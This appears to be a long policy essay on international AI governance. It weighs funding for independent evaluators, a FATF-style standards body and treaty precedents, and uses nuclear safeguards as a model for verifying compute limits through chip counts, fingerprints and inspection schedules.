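| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Most of what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and architecture | No |
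| OpenAI's four assessors | Donors for METR; the funding of the others varies | Selected models, records and staff | No |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | No, but other officials can |
| European Commission | Taxpayers | Whatever it can legally demand | Yes, sale in the EU |

### Paying for examiners without letting companies choose them

A law could combine parts of these arrangements. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund, an agency would assign them evaluators from an approved list, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests, as in Gujarat. The evaluators would have a legal right to enter premises, see records and interview staff in private. They would report to an agency that could hold back a model, so a developer could not end the examination by ending the contract.

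The cost would be modest. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen suggests that Congress spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation for defence, health and critical services. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the larger amount equally, each would pay less than $17 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years as part of its partnership with Accenture, or an average of at least $200 million a year.

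Skilled examiners are harder to find than money. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the companies. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers had six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Until there are more examiners, the law should at least require them to state which findings a person has checked.

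## Getting states to apply a common standard

Even an examiner with strong legal powers can usually use them in only one country. If another country has weaker rules, a developer can move its riskiest work there, much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with lenient inspectors. States can prevent this by applying the same standard. They could agree on one by treaty, but treaties can take years to negotiate and ratify. Governments have persuaded nearly every country to commit to the same rules against money laundering without a treaty.

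### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The leaders of the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 because drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks. Robert Trager (2026), who studies international AI governance at Oxford, notes that the leaders needed only a short paragraph in a summit declaration to do this. Within a year FATF had published 40 recommendations. Under these, countries should, for example, make money laundering a crime and require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

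Like ICAO, FATF reviews governments, not companies. Experts from other countries read the laws of the country under review, then spend two or three weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. They give one set of marks for how well the country's laws match FATF's recommendations and another for 11 outcomes, such as whether the country convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits. A country that has excellent laws but doesn't enforce them will do well only on the first set.

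A country with poor marks normally has about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with its government. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF calls on its members to make their banks take extra care with blacklisted countries.

Banks do most of the damage to a listed country. Suppose a German bank earns €50 for handling a payment from a grey-listed country, and one such payment in 100,000 leads to a €10 million fine. Fines then average €100 per payment, so the bank loses money by accepting these payments, even though nearly all of them are legitimate. Real fines can reach billions, and a bank may also lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks therefore avoid the country altogether, even though no government has ordered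 them to.

### What a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, covers 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It finds that grey-listing reduced the money coming in from abroad by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A country with a GDP of $100 billion would receive about $7.6 billion less in foreign investment, loans and deposits. Businesses and the government would find it harder to borrow, but the country wouldn't be $7.6 billion poorer, because foreigners expect to get most of that money back with a return. The true effect may be smaller, because countries that fail a review often have other problems that put investors off.

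The threat can change what governments do. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018, partly because it was doing too little to stop terrorist financing. In February 2020, a few days before a FATF meeting on the country's progress, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for terrorist financing. India and the United States had blamed him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks and demanded his prosecution for years. Pakistan left the list in October 2022.

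Listing a country can also harm ordinary people. When banks leave, families may pay more to receive money from relatives abroad, and charities that have done nothing wrong can lose their accounts. A similar system for AI could do the same, since a cloud company might find it cheaper to drop every customer in a listed country than to work out which ones are dangerous.

### Trager's plan for AI

On 3 December 2026, in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager proposed an AI standards body on the same model. He thinks China and the United States trust each other too little to sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI soon, but that a group of governments could set up a standards body within months, again by declaration. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that didn't.

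A certificate for France would mean that French laws and regulators met the standard, not that anyone had found a particular French model safe. The certificate's value would depend on what the standard required. Trager's examples include some real constraints, such as a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. Countries might also have to require outside evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only if it was strictly supervised and people could stop it. But members could use the same system to spread a standard that merely required companies to publish a safety policy.

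The body would get some of its information from public records. For example, it could check American laws and executive orders to see whether companies had to report incidents, without visiting the companies. Leading developers would share other information under agreements. Companies that rent out chips and servers would also analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks report suspicious payments, according to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. If every member imposed this duty, providers would not have to worry about losing customers to competitors in other member states that monitored less. In time, the reports could lead to a global register of computing power.

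Members would put pressure on a country that failed to meet the standard by refusing to trade with it in AI. They could reject AI products and services that had passed through badly regulated countries, and withhold advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Several countries control something that chipmakers need. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and Germany its precision optics. South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. Countries that met the standard would get easier access to models, computing power and trade deals.

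### The 2023 version

Trager developed the core of this plan three years earlier with colleagues from several universities and Microsoft. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) for their oversight of civilian AI. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the United States could join without giving foreign inspectors a chance to learn its companies' secrets, and a regulator could act quickly when it found a violation. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

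Trager and colleagues' most original idea addresses a common problem with sanctions: each country would like the others to punish an offender while it keeps selling to the offender itself. They suggested that, after a transition period, a country should have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. If Brazil failed its review, for example, and Japan kept selling it chips, Japan would lose its certificate too, and with it access to the other members' markets. Countries would then have to act together only if they wanted to avoid enforcing the rules.

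This arrangement works best against a country that the others can do without. If Brazil failed to apply the standard, Japan would lose one customer by enforcing the rules and perhaps dozens by refusing to enforce them. If the United States failed, Japan would have to choose between its fellow members and the country that supplies most of its frontier models and helps defend it. It might well choose the United States, and other members might too.

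### Who could put pressure on the United States or China?

FATF has a poor record with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on revealing who really owns a company, which helps catch money launderers. The country's other ratings were good enough to keep it off the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. FATF makes decisions by consensus, so a few objecting members can prevent a listing.

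Trager's new body would have the same difficulty. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Foreign Affairs, so the body would be much weaker unless both countries joined. To attract them, Trager would give them permanent seats in the core group, which would decide by consensus, though he insists that they would still have to follow the rules. But if consensus includes the country under review, either one could block its own listing. The rules could exclude that country from the decision, as the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe did in 1992 when it used a "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia, but Washington and Beijing would be less willing to join on those terms.

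Trager thinks the body would be worth creating even if both stayed out at first, because their companies want to sell in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, and need parts from some of these places. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to let AI companies into their combined markets only if they accept pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

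A careful American developer could satisfy LaForge and Orr's conditions by itself, but under Trager's plan it might lose its foreign customers because Congress had failed to pass a law. This would give it a strong reason to lobby for the law, but in the meantime it would suffer for something it couldn't control. Conditions on companies would probably also work sooner. American technology firms have followed European privacy law since 2018 to keep their European customers, while Congress has still not passed a comparable federal law.

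The United States could also retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that would have fallen mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would be in an even weaker position, because they rely on American military support. The Netherlands and Taiwan could severely damage American AI by withholding chipmaking machines or chips, but they would be very reluctant to do so.

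China is harder to threaten with the loss of chips because the United States and its allies already restrict its supply. Chinese chipmakers have never had access to the most advanced Dutch lithography machines. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes China as short of chips, so a body that offered it better access in exchange for following safety rules might have more influence than one that threatened to cut off its remaining supply. But the American government would have to agree to the offer, and many American politicians want to preserve their country's lead.

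Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair FATF's group on risk, also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model for AI. Private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites. Wagman (2026) writes in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that FATF is "far from perfect" but changed behaviour on a large scale. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, with a wider group such as the G20 to keep up the pressure. That seems right, because the FATF method is good at bringing in other countries once the most powerful ones support a rule, but there is little evidence that it can make powerful countries accept a rule they oppose.

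### Good laws and badly behaved companies

Between 2007 and 2015, the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, handled about €200 billion for customers outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. Much of the money was suspicious. Denmark belonged to FATF throughout, both countries had laws against money laundering, and neither was on the grey list. An employee at the branch warned his superiors in 2013, but the public learned the scale of the problem only years later.

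FATF added the separate marks for outcomes in 2013 because a law can look better than the conduct of the companies it covers. In a 2022 review of its own work, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were still struggling to make those laws effective. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that criminals could use AI to find the countries with the weakest enforcement and route their money through them.

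An AI body would therefore need to test outcomes from the start. Trager and colleagues (2023) wanted this and cited FATF's 11 outcomes as a model. Testing outcomes would be harder for AI because nobody has agreed on what they should be. A reviewer could ask how many dangerous training runs a regulator had stopped, but a low number might mean either that companies were careful or that the regulator wasn't looking for such runs. More useful questions would be whether the regulator had learned of incidents before the press reported them, and what it had required companies to change.

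Reports from computing providers would help, within limits. A provider can easily see that a customer has rented 16,000 chips for 69 days, but it can't easily tell whether the customer's model is learning to design proteins or to write advertisements, especially if the data is encrypted. Several of the largest developers also own their chips, so Google would have to report on itself. Microsoft and Amazon would have to report on customers in which they have invested billions of dollars. Banks sometimes have similar conflicts of interest, but large fines give them a reason to report anyway, and an AI scheme would need comparable fines.

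Neither the reviews nor the reports would reliably uncover a secret government project. Trager accepts that the body he proposes couldn't stop one without tracking chips and inspecting sites.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Treaties are binding under international law, so some drafters will prefer one. The most thorough study of how much difference this makes, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is discouraging. It looked for every study that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. According to Democracy Without Borders, the search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. The paper then statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

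Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in other fields, such as human rights and the environment, mostly did not. The treaties that worked seemed to do so because governments absorbed new norms as they joined, rather than through slower legal processes. Of the design features they compared, only enforcement mechanisms looked capable of making treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

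These results don't prove that a penalty clause would make an AI treaty work. Governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Few treaties outside trade and finance have such mechanisms, so there is little evidence on them. That is probably why Poirier and Hoffman, in their advice to policymakers, write only that enforcement "could" lead to better results. FATF isn't based on a treaty, so the study doesn't cover its success or failure.

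Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that international agreements with "a trade component" are much more likely to work. That claim goes further than the study's finding. A treaty that cuts tariffs usually makes both sides richer, so each has a reason to keep it. A safety treaty that uses trade as a punishment requires countries to give something up, so the success of tariff agreements doesn't show that it would work.

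A better precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. Trade restrictions weren't the only reason. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them.

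The protocol's members also considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. Trager's import restrictions could run into the same problem. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but can't tell by examining a car whether its engineers used an uncertified AI model to design the brakes. Members could more easily restrict direct access to a model, or exports of large physical goods such as chipmaking machines.

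### What the existing instruments require

Governments have already produced several international agreements and forums on AI, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but signatories are bound by the convention only if they ratify it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

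States that ratify the convention must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though they don't have to impose one. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, so a dangerous training run would usually fall outside it. States can either apply its terms directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way, as the EU can through its AI Act. The members meet to discuss how the convention is working, but they have no power to punish one another.

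The Delhi Declaration came out of the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, so it has much broader support than the convention. But it commits them to much less, because none of it is binding. The declaration supports wider access to AI and secure, trustworthy systems, and describes several voluntary projects.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, calls on companies developing advanced AI to test their models, report incidents and protect their model weights, among other things. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. This makes companies easier to compare. It could also save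 Trager's body some work, because a government could make the questionnaire compulsory and have a regulator verify the answers.

The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss it. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact that the General Assembly adopted in 2024, as Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* explains. Neither can make rules, but the panel could still help a standards body, because countries that distrust American or Chinese experts may accept its account of the risks. But Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* reports that rich and developing countries differ sharply about what makes AI dangerous, and that negotiations on a binding treaty for autonomous weapons recently suffered a setback.

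China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasised sharing technology with developing countries and coordinating national rules, but included no power to inspect companies or stop a model. A country that can't afford its own frontier models may find an organisation that offers technology more attractive than one that mainly threatens to withhold it.

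| Instrument | Form | Who has to do what | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States that ratify must protect rights and assess risks | None |
| Delhi Declaration | Summit declaration | Nobody has a legal duty | None |
| OECD framework for the Hiroshima code | Voluntary questionnaire | Companies that take part describe their practices | None, apart from bad publicity |
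| UN panel and dialogue | UN resolution | Experts report and governments talk | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | Intergovernmental organisation | Members cooperate on technology and rules | None |

### Where a standards body could begin

Brookings argues that the G7 should accept the AI executives' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help write them and the results are enforceable. The G7 would be a natural founder because it created FATF, but it doesn't include China, India or South Korea. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a single group of democracies can't govern risks that affect everyone. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes all three countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to pursue global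 safeguards, and adds that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers prepare a joint position for the AI summit in Geneva in June.

Both leading countries have shown some signs of interest. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, and in November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint safeguards, according to the Bulgarian summary of Trager's essay. Neither leader has committed to letting other countries judge his country's laws.

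Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. FATF's history suggests that it helps to have an organisation in place beforehand. FATF didn't publish its first blacklist until 2000, 11 years after it was founded. But when terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001, it already had staff, members and a method of review, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks.

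## Verifying compliance between rivals: nuclear safeguards

FATF's reviewers can read a country's laws and interview its officials, but they would probably never find a secret government laboratory. Nuclear inspectors have to look for such laboratories. They start by counting the materials needed for a bomb, to check whether a country is following the rule that forbids most countries to make one.

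### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations' atomic energy commission, offered to give them up under a plan in which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel. The American report he drew on had concluded that inspectors alone couldn't prevent countries from building weapons, because a country could run a legal plant for years and then switch it to weapons production. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment.

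Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs only once the authority was working, so Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the inspections later, which would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

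An AI treaty would also have to settle whether inspections or a slowdown comes first. A country that is ahead will want inspections before it slows down, while one that is behind will want the leader to slow down first.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, was a much more modest body. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons, but it owns no mines or power plants. At first it could inspect only the particular reactors and materials that a government had agreed to submit.

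Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 countries belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has some.

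Most countries have promised not to build a nuclear bomb, so an inspector who finds plutonium missing has evidence of a possible breach. Counting AI chips couldn't reveal a breach in the same way today, because no treaty limits how many a country can own or use.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A government begins by declaring its nuclear facilities, giving the IAEA their designs, and reporting how much material each one holds. The operator of each facility then keeps accounts, much as a shopkeeper tracks stock. At intervals it measures everything on the site and compares the result with the books:

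material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships 25 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If it measures only 104.8 kg, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. The missing material could be stuck in a pipe, the scales could be slightly wrong, or somebody could have taken it.

IAEA inspectors visit to check the operator's figures. They count containers, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory. They also put seals on containers and install cameras so they don't have to measure the same material again on every visit. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but the operator has to explain it and the inspectors measure the contents again.

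The agency most wants to detect a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, including what it would lose in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Critics consider these figures too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

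The IAEA also sets itself a time limit for detection, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. The limit is one month for separated plutonium, which is nearly ready to use, and three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, which the country would first have to extract chemically. It is one year for ordinary reactor uranium, which needs much more enrichment.

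Accounting works least well at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that a plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over about 25 years than it should have according to its books. They later explained most of the difference, and nobody found evidence of theft. The IAEA therefore relies heavily at such plants on cameras, seals and inspectors who are present whenever the plant is running.

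### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They always found the uranium that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, in other buildings on the same site and at plants elsewhere, thousands of people were trying to make a bomb. One of their methods enriched uranium with huge electromagnets, a Second World War technique that most experts considered obsolete.

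Inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared facilities, so they did not see Iraq's undeclared enrichment work. They learned of it after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council demanded much wider access. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

Iraq had also planned to cheat with its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. Inspectors visited twice a year, which gave Iraq time to try this, but the war interrupted the work.

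In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to check for uranium particles too small to see. In 2003, such samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, although much of it turned out to have come on second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

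About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. A government with something to hide can refuse to sign it, though refusing may make others suspicious.

### What happens after inspectors find a violation

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out.

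North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The following month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty after all, and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which did not impose broad sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Better measurements would not have solved the problem, because inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before the test.

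The IAEA can't punish a country itself, but its board can report one to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a response. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto. If the Security Council also enforced an AI treaty, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, could each block any action against themselves.

Iran stayed in the treaty while it enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactor needed. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the agency's estimate, Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks damaged the plants, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency, which reported in November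 that it had not been able to verify this stock since the attacks. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but their agreement did not itself return inspectors to the sites.

### What inspectors could count in AI

AI inspectors would need to measure an input that is as hard to replace in AI development as plutonium is in nuclear weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would use training compute. The chips that supply it are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so a government can find them, count them and block their sale. The amount and quality of training data also affect what a model can do, but there is no standard way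 to measure them.

Accounts of AI chips could follow the nuclear pattern. A government would declare its large data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Chipmakers would report sales by serial number, and owners would report every chip they transferred or scrapped. Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, some of which gets stuck in pipes, because inspectors could count them one by one.

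Inspectors could also count new chips as they leave the factory. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with missiles under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range, ground-launched missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles at its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years. It required no new science, and the inspectors didn't have to see how the missiles were made.

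The difficulty is the chips that companies have already bought. There is no complete register of them, and smugglers have moved many across borders. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) put the number that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that an accurate starting inventory would be hard to establish.

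A country's developers may also use chips in other countries. Chinese companies can rent American chips in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department acted on 16 November to restrict this, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A register would therefore have to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

Some of the checks that a treaty would need are available now, while others have only worked in experiments or on paper.

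| What inspectors want to know | Possible check | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images and electricity records | Ready for very large sites, unreliable for small ones |
| How many new chips are there? | Factory records and counts at the gate | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Are the declared chips still there? | Serial numbers, seals and visits | Ready for declared sites |
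| Has someone moved a chip abroad? | Timing its replies to trusted servers | Early products exist, but they need protection from tampering |
| Is a site training a model or serving customers? | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Research |
| Did a training run stay within the limit? | Secure records on the chips, which inspectors check against the developer's account | Research |

The location check uses the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a thousandth of a second. If a chip replies to a server within two thousandths of a second, it can be at most 200 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Someone could still copy the chip's secret identification key and answer from another machine, so the key has to be very hard to extract.

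Finding out what a chip has been used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested that each chip could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, while the developer kept a full record of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched. A chip used to train an undeclared model would hold a fingerprint that the declared training could not account for.

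Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000, and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But this assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the owner lets them choose from all its chips. Researchers still have to build a recording system that a government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chips can't falsify.

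Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. When a company serves customers, its chips generate answers. They also generate many answers during reinforcement learning, and the developer uses the best ones to improve the model. A forbidden training run could therefore look much like a chatbot serving many customers.

Developers would also worry about secrets, because a foreign inspector who reran part of a company's training could learn its methods. Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem, because a country can't let a rival examine its warhead designs. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed equipment that would measure a sealed container and show only a yes or no. They built prototypes, but neither government ever used the equipment to verify its warheads. An AI version would run the checks on a computer that both sides had examined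 beforehand and that released only the result.

### How often to inspect

An inspector needs to arrive before a forbidden run has finished. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A training run typically gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. With 1,000 such chips, a developer does 4 × 10^17 operations a second. If the treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP, the time to reach it is:

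10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

With 100 chips, the same run takes ten times as long.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

If inspectors visit a site with 1,000 chips every 30 days, the owner can start a 29-day training run as soon as they leave and finish it the day before they return. The owner can then copy the weights onto a portable drive and wipe the chips. With a visit every 14 days, the inspectors would arrive when the run was at most about half done. If they needed a week to analyse their findings, and their governments needed another week to stop the run, it would end on day 28, a day before completion.

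Unannounced visits can work better than a fixed timetable because the owner can't plan around them. If inspectors visit a site at random, once every ten days on average, the chance that they miss a 29-day run entirely is about 6%. A site with 100 chips needs far fewer visits. Even with one visit a month on average, the chance of missing a 289-day run is less than 1 in 10,000.

Visits alone can't safeguard a site with 10,000 chips or more, because a training run there could finish within three days. Like the largest plutonium plants, these sites would need continuous monitoring through cameras, seals and electronic records. Inspectors would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring systems.

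Small sites are harder to find than large ones. A chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A hidden cluster of 100 chips therefore needs about 150 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary office building. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is very difficult to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Frequent visits to declared sites wouldn't reveal a cluster of either size that the government had left off its list, as Iraq did with its enrichment plants.

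A high limit on training compute is much easier to verify than a low one, but it also permits more dangerous models. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100 chips would reach 10^21 FLOP in about seven hours, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to watch an enormous number of small clusters. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer with 1,000 chips would need about eight years, and one that wanted to finish in a month would need 100,000 chips.

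Any inspection timetable would soon be out of date. If chips became twice as fast, the 29-day run would take about 14 and a half days, and inspectors who came every 14 days would be too late to stop it. Better training methods would also loosen the limit. The IAEA has been able to use the same 8 kg for decades because the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Altman and colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed and secured them. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into law. The authority would deal with risks to human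 survival and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The real IAEA has less power than this. It can report that a country has broken its promises, but it can't close a reactor or forbid a government to turn one on. A body that could restrict the use of a model would in that respect be closer to the authority Baruch proposed, and governments would probably find it as hard to accept.

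The IAEA also does most of its checking in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect some civilian sites but don't have to open their weapons programmes to it. An AI agency that worked like this would inspect countries such as Brazil but not the United States and China, where companies build most of the frontier models. The treaties between Washington and Moscow, which let the two rivals inspect each other for decades, are therefore a better precedent for the two leading AI powers. Under the last treaty, New START, each side could inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, which suggests that rivals may stop inspections when relations are at their worst.

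Companies own many nuclear plants. The IAEA makes its agreement with the government, which then requires the company to keep accounts of its nuclear material and admit the inspectors. The fact that private companies build AI, whereas governments built the first bombs, is therefore less of an obstacle to similar safeguards than it may seem.

AI is also far more widely useful than enriched uranium. Few businesses need uranium, so strict controls on it inconvenience hardly anyone. The chips that train a frontier model can also analyse hospital scans or check bank transactions for fraud. Inspectors would have to identify forbidden uses without slowing ordinary ones much. A rule for only the largest clusters would spare most businesses, and Altman and colleagues wanted to exempt smaller projects from licences and audits.

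The most serious difference is that people can copy AI models. If inspectors find 8 kg of stolen plutonium, they can take it back, but they can't recall copied weights. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. An AI inspectorate could therefore hope to control the training of new models but could do little about models people already had. It would be most useful if countries agreed to it before anyone trained a model too dangerous to keep.

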